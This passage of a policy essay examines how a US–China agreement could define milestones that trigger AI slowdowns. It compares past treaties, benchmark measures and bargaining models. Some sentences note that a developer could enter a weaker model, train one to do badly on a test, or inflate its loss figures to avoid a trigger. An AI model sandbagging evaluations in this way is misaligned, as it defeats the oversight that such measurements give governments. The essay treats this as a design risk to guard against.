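The new target date passed as well. In March 2025, just before the last day of a Council meeting, delegates learned that The Metals Company's American subsidiary would apply to mine under United States law instead. The United States has its own seabed mining statute and has never joined the Convention, although the 1994 changes were meant partly to meet its objections. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) says that the Authority's secretary-general called any unilateral mining a violation of international law. In April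 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make such mining easier.

By October 2026, American deep-sea mining claim areas rivalled the International Seabed Authority's licences in size (The Maritime Executive, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, 2026). In September, conservation groups had sued the US ocean agency for certifying The Metals Company's exploration application without releasing the supporting documents to the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

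Meanwhile, the Authority opened an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. Two of the company's subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, took the Authority to the law of the sea tribunal. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) says these are the first contested cases to come before the tribunal's seabed chamber, which made interim orders in July 2026 without deciding who was right. That month the Council was still working on its third consolidated draft, and 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause. The Council will meet again in March and July 2027.

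In this case, the definition worked and the trigger fired on a known date. The failure came afterwards, because a treaty deadline cannot make 36 governments agree, especially when each can block the result. The treaty's membership then made things worse by giving the company somewhere else to go.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The technologies these treaties anticipated were slow to arrive. Nobody has mined the Moon in the 47 years since the treaty, and lasers never replaced interceptors. The British ship *Challenger* found seabed nodules in 1873. The Metals Company lifted about 3,000 tonnes of them in a 2022 trial, but commercial mining in international waters has not begun. The Moon and laser cases therefore provide little evidence about how governments behave once the awaited technology exists, which leaves only the seabed case.

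AI research automation is arriving within a few years, so some of the problems with earlier treaties might not recur. The officials who negotiate an agreement in 2027 could still be in office when it activates, and could explain what they meant. Its technical terms would have less time to become outdated than the ABM Treaty's phrase "currently consisting of" had between 1972 and 1985. An agreement between two governments would also be simpler to negotiate than one among the Authority's more than 170 members. The ABM Treaty, which had two parties, took about two and a half years to negotiate.

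Two and a half years is still far too long if the talks begin after the trigger is met, when AI progress may already have sped up. The 1994 agreement gave the Council two years to finish its task, and the Council has now spent more than five years on it.

Delay has also been safer on the seabed than it would be in AI. The chair of the Authority's technical commission told the Council in July that many contractors were spending much less on exploration than planned, which the contractors blamed on the missing rules. Mining companies want a secure right to the nodules before they pay for ships, so the absence of an agreement slows them down. An AI company needs no such right to train its next model, so a delay in negotiations would not slow it down.

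The Metals Company's change of route has a closer parallel in AI, where a company facing limits in one country could rent computing power in another that had stayed out of the agreement. International law may still restrain a seabed miner that works through a country outside the Convention. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law requires the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental harm, even though it never joined the Convention. No comparable body of customary law on AI research would bind a country that stayed out of an agreement.

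### What applies while governments are talking

A duty to negotiate is much stronger if the treaty also settles what happens until the talks succeed. Under the ABM Treaty, even on Sofaer's reading, neither country could deploy a new kind of defence until both agreed, so the government that wanted to go ahead had to persuade the other. Under the 1994 seabed agreement, by contrast, an applicant can ask for provisional approval if the Council fails to agree.

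An AI agreement could copy the ABM arrangement. When the trigger fired, both countries would hold their largest training runs at the current size until they agreed on something else. They could define and rehearse this simple duty beforehand and leave for later the questions that nobody can answer yet, such as which safeguards are good enough. Forethought's one-month pause would be a hold of this kind, but a government that wanted to race could attend the convention and then resume when the pause ended. If the hold had no end date, whichever country benefited more from it would have no reason to finish the talks.

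The parties might try to solve this by threatening to withdraw. In May 1972 Smith told the Soviet delegation that if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years, the United States would have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. They reached no such agreement in that time, and the one they signed in 1979 never came into force. The United States still stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002.

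## Which milestones could a treaty name?

The drafters of the Moon Agreement had little more than the word "feasible" to define their trigger. Drafters of an AI agreement can now choose among several measures that companies and outside evaluators already publish. A good trigger would use words that both governments interpret the same way and a quantity that a rival can observe. It would also be hard for companies to stay just below the threshold on purpose, and the trigger would activate the agreement before AI became dangerous. None of the current candidates meets all four criteria, and AI has already passed several of the levels that drafters might choose.

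### The share of research that AI does

The simplest milestone to state is a percentage, such as AI doing 90% of a laboratory's research, but it is much harder to calculate. Suppose a laboratory's work consists of 900 coding tasks that would each take a person one hour, and 100 decisions about experiments that would each take 20 hours. If AI does all the coding and people make all the decisions, AI does 90% of the tasks but only 31% of the work measured in hours.

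Most published figures don't directly measure how much AI research is automated. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That figure measures output, and some of the extra code may come from experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before.

A company could also keep its percentage down without slowing its research, for instance by having an employee approve every experiment an AI proposed. A foreign government would struggle to tell whether the employee had actually reviewed them. Wagman's warning sign, rapid growth in this percentage, would also need an agreed method of calculation.

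### How much AI speeds up progress

A speed-up in AI progress is closer to what the parties fear. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises a threshold of this kind from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes capabilities progressing, or expects them to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

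METR spent months examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated, in a report of 5 November, that the company's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

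Anthropic agreed five days later, in a filing for its stock market listing. It based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with a document Anthropic had issued the day before about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think this model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A treaty that used the word "expects" would therefore have activated in November, while one that required observed results from a released model might not have. A treaty based on expectations gives earlier warning, but a rival government can't inspect what a company expects.

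OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their thresholds differently. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a "High" level, at which AI helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, relative to how they worked in 2024. Current agents arguably do this. The "Critical" level is much further off. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has separate levels for acceleration and automation. The first requires AI progress to be substantially faster than historical rates, which METR's estimate for Anthropic would seem to satisfy. The second requires AI that can replace any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost, and there is no sign of that yet.

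Drafters could borrow one of these thresholds, since the companies already have staff who test for them. They would have to settle on fixed wording and find someone to apply it. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for signs of dramatic acceleration before its release in September, but said it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### Choosing good experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments. The system under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on one H100 chip. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. The baseline for each of the eight tasks is the best attempt by 24 human experts working under the same conditions. If the best human attempt takes 20 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the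 model has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An agreement that named expert-level experiment choice on this test as its milestone would already be active. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025; before that, it doubled every 14 months. If drafters set the threshold at 10, a model would reach it around spring 2027 at the recent rate, or in early 2029 at the older one.

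The same runs show no acceleration when Jaffe and Sherburn ignore computing time and compare only the final results. On that measure, models have doubled their performance every 14.6 months since 2023. The multiplier also depends on the tasks, the time allowed, the coding agent and the skill of the experts, so a treaty would have to specify all of these. A company that wanted to delay the agreement's activation could enter a weaker model, or train one to do badly.

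TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on, and its tasks are deliberately easy to score. Models do worse when they have to judge what is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50% and the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR staff found none of the tests useful.

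Any such test will become outdated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, which is a problem for a treaty whose test might not matter for years.

### Pretraining loss

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, before they use *reinforcement learning* to teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

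In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. When they reached a limit, they would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

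Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea but objected that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

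Kaplan adds that a company could easily worsen its loss figure on purpose without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that switched its models from next-word prediction to another training objective, because it might have honest reasons for the change.

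A limit on loss might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways nobody intended. Larsen and colleagues still favour such a limit as one part of a slowdown, but they think it plausible that later training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a trigger based only on loss might never fire.

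Nobody outside the companies could have checked these figures before they were published. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic sells, and a rival that tested only public products would have missed it.

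### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of these quantities to define, and inspectors can at least count chips, but it is an increasingly poor measure of what a model can do. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that outsiders often overestimate the figure. A treaty with a trigger of 10^26 operations would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Lowering the trigger to 10^25 would make the agreement apply immediately.

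Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research. A treaty could therefore count all the computing power a company uses for research, instead of the operations in one training run. A company couldn't evade such a count by splitting its work into smaller runs, but no one could tell from the total whether people or AI had chosen the experiments.

The table compares the measures. The ratings are judgements.

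| Measure | Latest figure | Would both sides read it alike? | Can a rival observe it? | Is it hard to stay below on purpose? | Would it activate before the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research | No agreed figure | No | No | No | Probably, if set well below 100% |
| Speed-up of progress | About 2 times at Anthropic | Only with a fixed baseline | No | Moderately | Uncertain, since acceleration has to begin first |
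| Experiment choice | 2.3 times the best experts | Yes, with a fixed test | Only if companies enter their best models | No | Yes, perhaps too early |
| Pretraining loss | Falling 7 times as fast since February 2026 | Yes, with a shared text sample | No | No | Uncertain, since it misses later training |
| Training compute | Under 10^26 operations for most 2026 Claude models | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unreliable |

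Drafters could combine several measures and activate the agreement when any one of them crosses its threshold. Kaplan would track loss, a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up research. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger would have to keep all four from crossing their thresholds. This would cause more false alarms, but in the earlier illustrative calculation they did much less harm than missed alarms.

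### One clause and its disputes

Suppose the two governments agree on a single sentence saying that the duties begin when "AI speeds up a developer's research fivefold". That speedup is about the same as the one in OpenAI's Critical level. If AI worked fifty times as fast as people, it would have to do about 82% of the research work to produce that speedup, according to the Amdahl's law formula given earlier.

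Whether a company has passed the threshold depends on how the treaty defines "research", which a lawyer could dispute. If it means writing code, Anthropic passed the threshold by June 2026, with eight times its earlier output. If it means reducing pretraining loss, OpenAI passed it in February. If it means improving overall capability, METR estimates only about a twofold increase for Anthropic.

The clause also gives no baseline. Anthropic compares its progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, OpenAI with 2024, and METR with a period that ended in October 2025, by which time AI was already writing code. With a poor baseline, progress can seem to speed up because of AI when it has another cause. For example, a company's researchers might make steady progress for two years but be unable to get a large training run to work. If they then fix the problem and put everything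 they have learned into models released over the next six months, those six months will contain two and a half years of progress, five times the normal rate, without any help from AI. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks something like this explains the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss, since the company had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years.

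Even with an agreed baseline, the parties could dispute how much of the speed-up came from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody attributed that speed-up to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same training method had arrived there later. METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, so its view that AI caused most of the acceleration deserves more weight, but outsiders cannot check that view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. To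 confirm that the trigger had been met, foreign governments would need that evidence, and they are the parties Anthropic would least want to have it.

The clause doesn't name anyone to do the measuring. A company could survey its own staff, as Anthropic did for a February 2026 report on the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey was little use as evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

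An outside panel would do better but still be unsure. METR's range for Anthropic runs from 65% to 150% of its central estimate. With the same proportional uncertainty, a panel that had to be confident that the speed-up exceeded five would wait until its central estimate reached about 7.7. A panel that had to act as soon as five was plausible would act at about 3.3. The parties would have to choose a standard of proof beforehand, and that choice matters more than whether the clause says "fourfold" or "sixfold".

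The clause would also need to define "a developer". A start-up that did hardly any research last year can go five times as fast by hiring people, so the definition needs a minimum size, as well as a rule for subsidiaries, contractors and military laboratories. Measuring the progress of a country's best systems would avoid the need for a definition, but might give a different answer. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace, but the industry's best models did not improve four times as fast, because the two companies took turns having the best model.

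A longer clause could prevent some of these arguments. The duties might begin when any developer above a certain size gains more than a fixed number of points in six months on an agreed index of capability, whatever the cause. A fixed number needs no historical baseline, and "whatever the cause" means the governments would not have to determine how much AI contributed. The agreement would also activate if the gain came from human ingenuity or a very large purchase of chips. That may be acceptable, since safeguards can fall behind fast progress whatever its source. Both governments would still need scores for unreleased models.

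### Milestones already passed, and those still ahead

Early milestones were already losing their use as triggers when Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. If an agreement signed in 2027 named a twofold speed-up, expert-level experiment choice or a model trained with 10^25 operations, its duties would begin on the day it took effect. Larsen and colleagues would welcome that, because they think the case for slowing down is already clear. But a government that had agreed to sign because the duties seemed distant would probably notice that they applied immediately.

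Several milestones seem not to have been reached yet. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well short of a sustained fivefold speed-up. Models are still worse than experienced researchers at judging research proposals, and METR's staff have yet to see an AI-designed evaluation they would use. Recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense had not begun by June.

Research judgement may be the most useful of these for a treaty, because AI would probably need it before it could run a laboratory alone. It is also the hardest to score. The TASTE benchmark has only 92 pairs of proposals, so a model that agreed with the researchers 70% of the time would be six or seven pairs short of the human level. A dispute about those few pairs could decide whether two governments had to slow down.

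Nobody knows when the later milestones will arrive. IFP cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that date full automation of AI research to 2028 or earlier, and a simple METR model in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

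If talks began now and took as long as those for the ABM Treaty, they would end in mid-2029. AI would have passed every milestone by then if Todd's extrapolation holds. Under METR's simple model, the drafters would have about three years left before almost complete automation.

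## Why would rival governments disagree about the trigger?

Even if both governments interpreted a measure the same way, they would still have to choose the threshold and decide whom it binds. Those choices determine which country stops first and how far ahead it is when it does, so the governments would bargain over a technical definition much as they would over tariffs.

### A worked example with a three-month lead

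How much each country gains or loses depends on the size of the lead, which nobody knows exactly. Benchmark scores are a poor measure of how well a model does research, and companies keep some of their models private. IFP estimates the lead at about eight months, but this example assumes three to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose an American system crosses the threshold on 1 January 2029, when Chinese AI is three months behind. Suppose also that once a country crosses the threshold, it progresses at four times its old pace unless it stops. The table shows where each country would be on 1 April, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

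| Rule | American AI | Chinese AI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 12 months past the threshold | At the threshold | 12 months |
| Shared trigger | At the threshold | 3 months short of it | 3 months |
| Separate triggers | At the threshold | At the threshold | None |

With a shared trigger, both countries stop on 1 January and the United States keeps its three-month lead, whereas with separate triggers, the United States stops alone and China continues until it catches up.

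If the two governments cared only about their relative position in AI, Washington would most prefer no agreement, then a shared trigger, then separate triggers, and Beijing would rank them in reverse. Fear of a disaster could still lead both to accept a shared trigger, but American negotiators would think they were giving up nine extra months of lead they could have gained, while Chinese negotiators would think they were promising to stay behind. If Beijing expected to be ahead by 2029, the two governments would swap views.

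The table assumes that Chinese laboratories can keep up their pace with no new American work to learn from. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates a follower's progress into what it achieves itself and what it picks up from the leader. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less to pick up, so it slows down as it approaches. If *u* is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own progress at the moment of the halt, and the follower had been keeping pace until then, the simplest version of the model gives

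catch-up time = lead × (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

A follower three months behind catches up in three months if it borrows none of its progress, in about 4.2 months if it borrows half, and in about six months if it borrows four-fifths.

The American and Chinese governments disagree publicly about how much Chinese developers borrow from American models. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). This is *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce had rejected a similar accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, arguing that distillation was common in both countries.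 Separate triggers would erode the American lead more slowly if Washington is right than if Beijing is.

Gan also estimates the risk of a global catastrophe under each arrangement, using a scenario in which the follower starts six months behind. The risk is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27% if both do. The inputs are illustrative, and these results assume that the first country to finish its programme ends the danger from both. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own programme, even a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79%. In the main version, though, nearly all the safety comes from the leader's pause, and whether the follower also pauses mostly affects who ends up ahead, so the choice between shared and separate triggers would be mainly about power.

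A frozen lead also protects the leader less as time passes, because both countries keep adding chips during a pause. In the same scenario, a follower that secretly resumed on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

### How the wording favours one side

Each candidate measure would bind one country sooner than the other. A trigger based on training compute would probably affect American companies first, because they have more chips. A trigger that counted only released models would favor companies that keep their strongest systems private, as Anthropic does, over Chinese companies that publish their weights for anyone to test.

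Rival governments might also disagree about how high to set the threshold. A low threshold would freeze today's lead almost at once, while a high one would give the follower time to catch up or the leader time to pull away. A Chinese government that trusted its chip industry would want a high threshold, and one that expected export controls to hold it back would want a low one. Either side might also change its mind after signing, as the Reagan administration did about lasers under the ABM Treaty.

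### Fearon on bargaining and enforcement

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states involves both a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem, whereas political scientists used to ask which of the two a given case mainly involved. States first have to agree on one of several possible deals, and then they have to prevent cheating. A deal that they expect to last longer is easier to enforce but harder to agree on.

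The model's enforcement stage covers the familiar half of this argument. Suppose a deal produces a benefit of 1 a year, of which one state receives *z*. If that state cheats, it gains *a* a year until the other side detects and responds to the cheating, which takes a time *D*. Cooperation then ends for good, which costs the cheat *c* a year. If the state discounts the future at a rate *r*, it will keep the deal when

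*rD* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

The other state faces the same test with its own share, 1 − *z*, and its own cost. A government that cares about the distant future has a small *r*, so it passes more easily. Faster detection also makes the test easier to pass.

Lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the state with the smaller share has less to lose. If *a* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.5 for both states, an even split can remain enforceable with a detection delay about 60% longer than an 80–20 split can. Gan finds a similar effect in AI. In the baseline example, each country expects half the control over the future if the race resumes, and monitoring can sustain a pause for about 19 months before the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. That falls to about 11 months if the leader expects 55% of the control, and to three months if it expects 60%.

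At the bargaining stage, Fearon supposes that only two deals are available, one better for each state. Each state holds out in the hope that the other will concede, and both suffer the cost of having no deal until one of them does. If the first state's share is *x* in its preferred deal and *y* in the other, and they don't settle immediately, the average wait is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

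Suppose the two deals are 60–40 splits in opposite directions and *r* is 10% a year. If the only harm from having no deal is the missed benefits, the states wait two and a half years on average. If they care more about the future and *r* is 5%, they wait five years. More patient states place a higher value on the better deal over its lifetime and mind a delay less, so both hold out longer.

The wait is much shorter when having no deal hurts. If *r* is 10% and the harm to each state from having no deal is five times the deal's yearly benefit, the average wait falls to about two months. But while the milestone is years away, going without the agreement does little harm, so neither government has much reason to concede. The harm grows as the milestone gets closer, but by then each government can better predict how the terms will affect it.

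Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will be short-lived. A freeze that expired after two years would give Washington and Beijing less to fight over than one with no end date. But it would be harder to enforce, since a government gives up less by cheating on a deal that is about to end.

The result depends partly on there being only two deals. Standard bargaining models predict that the states would agree at once if they could propose any compromise and fully knew each other's position. Long delays can return when each state is unsure what the other would accept. In later experiments, Tingley found that a costly breakdown becomes more likely when players are more likely to meet again, because a player who expects to grow weaker would rather fight early.

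Fearon cites other scholars' case studies, which found that negotiators usually struggled more over terms than over fear of cheating. Fearon points out that this evidence is skewed, because governments rarely negotiate seriously unless they think they can enforce the result. When they don't think so, Fearon expects them to discuss monitoring, sign something vague, or not bargain at all. The "minimum guardrails" that the two presidents agreed on in November look like one of these vague agreements.

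### What neither side wants to reveal

To negotiate a threshold, each government needs to know how automated its own laboratories are, and each has reasons to hide this from the other. If Washington insists on 90% automation when Beijing proposes 70%, Chinese officials may infer that an American laboratory is already near 70%. A government that knows its laboratories are far from automated can agree to a low threshold, but agreeing also signals how little they have automated.

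Compensation makes the problem worse. If the country that is behind gets paid for agreeing to freeze the other's lead, Chinese officials will want to make their AI look weak and American officials will want to make the gap look small. Companies have the opposite incentive, because investors reward them for appearing to be ahead.

In Fearon's model, a state can demonstrate a strong position only by holding out, because a state in a weak position would concede sooner. Holding out may work in trade talks that last for years, but it works badly when a few months of delay could change which state is ahead.

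### The American position

The Trump administration has shown little interest in a slowdown. The Center for American Progress reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Five days later, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Bessent objects to pausing alone, so a verified shared trigger would in principle address his concern. It would be less likely to satisfy Trump, because someone who believes his remark would not want to freeze a three-month lead that could grow to twelve months.

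The administration does not dismiss the danger entirely. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) notes that before a summit in May, Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as risks that needed both leaders' attention.

In his September essay, Amodei writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He believes these measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Anthropic has made a related argument for export controls, which it credits with protecting the democracies' large advantage in computing power.

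This combination makes sense for the leading country because a longer lead gives it more time to pause safely. In Gan's scenario, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. This suggests that protecting models from theft and distillation may help more than restricting chips. But both measures also make a shared trigger less attractive to China, which would be agreeing to freeze a wider gap.

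### The Chinese position

Beijing objected to the September essay. The Commerce Ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said, "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

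The Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) made more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, saw a contradiction in asking for cooperation while "explicitly seeking to widen the US technological lead over China". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Anthropic wanted protection from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who used to work with Amodei, said that once people believe AI will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. A state newspaper chose these experts, so their comments are better evidence of what Beijing wants to say in public than of what Chinese researchers think. Xiang's objection is still hard for an American negotiator to answer.

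Other Chinese statements are more favorable to some kind of agreement. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 call for a global framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible". Another official statement in the collection mentions "ensuring that mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". China's minister of state security has written about "accelerating the establishment of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry said in June that AI should not become an arena for confrontation between major powers.

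None of these statements endorses a slowdown or mentions a trigger. A stop button that each government controls for its own systems is also quite different from an agreement that would require China to stop its systems because of an American test result.

A private remark may explain some of the caution. The Townhall columnist pointed out to a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took over ten years after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". American writers tend to cite Cold War arms control as a success, but a Chinese official may remember that the Soviet Union collapsed.

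### Salib's threat to throttle

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. It says the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI, and to drop the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down. Export controls on chips are the obvious way to do the throttling.

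In Fearon's terms, the threat would make having no deal worse for China, so China should concede sooner. Unlike Amodei's approach, which would keep the controls whatever China does, the threat gives China a reason to sign, because Washington would withdraw it in return. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, speaking to ABC News, asked from Beijing's side what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

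The plan needs China to believe the threat, and recent American policy makes that difficult:

- In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved the more capable H200, as Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, describes.
- It held back new export controls that would have punished Chinese cyber-espionage, for fear of upsetting a trade truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026).
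- The most concrete result of the September summit in Washington was a proposal for mutual tariff cuts. Rhodium Group's *All Fun and Games?* estimates that these could raise each country's yearly exports by more than $10 billion, which both would put at risk by starting a new fight over technology.

China can also retaliate. *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit* (Chu, 2026) reports that Beijing quickly developed more ways to apply economic pressure after the October 2025 truce, even though the White House had said Beijing would effectively end its controls on rare-earth metals. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) describes a government that is building its long-term strength and isn't seeking breakthroughs with Trump. Such a government might respond to throttling by waiting, as Fearon predicts a patient government would.

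China's willingness to sign also depends on how close the race is. LawAI argues that evenly matched rivals have the most to gain from a truce, because both can then reach transformative AI at about the same time and keep the balance of power. On this view, throttling China's progress is counterproductive if it widens the gap that makes China unwilling to sign. But in Gan's model, a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Each side would then have less time to respond if the other cheated, which is a reason to doubt that closeness helps.

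### What could bridge the difference

The simplest compromise is to split the three-month American lead. China's duties could begin six weeks after an American system crossed the threshold. At its old pace, China would close half the gap in that time, so neither government would get its preferred version. In Fearon's model, governments also agree sooner when the competing deals are closer together.

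Washington could instead offer China concessions for accepting a shared trigger, and the one Chinese companies would notice most is access to more chips. But more chips would help China catch up quickly if it ever broke the agreement, which would weaken the protection Washington wanted from it. The chips may also be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing about the H200 decision that December, reported that the Chinese government had signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei's chips and let foreign ones fill the gaps. Carnegie also found no sign that Trump had received anything in return for the H200, and Washington would find it hard to bargain with a concession it has already made.

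An agreement could also impose unequal duties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines that an American company automates nearly all remote work while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, possibly nuclear, and the two governments agree that inspectors will mostly watch the American side. China might also receive the previous generation of models or a direct share of American economic growth. This would suit a country that feared the leader's next step more than it wanted to take that step itself. However, Congress seems unlikely to accept such a deal under a lesser threat.

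Payments may not work if China's main worry is military. Fearon distinguishes ordinary bargaining over shares from the fear that a rival will later use its larger share for coercion. He found little evidence of that fear in trade disputes, but the fear is much more plausible in AI. If Chinese leaders think a three-month lead could become decisive once the pause ends, they will want a guarantee about the restart, which payments would not provide. An agreement could have the United States restart three months after China, but then the United States would worry about the restart.

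### Countries that host the chips

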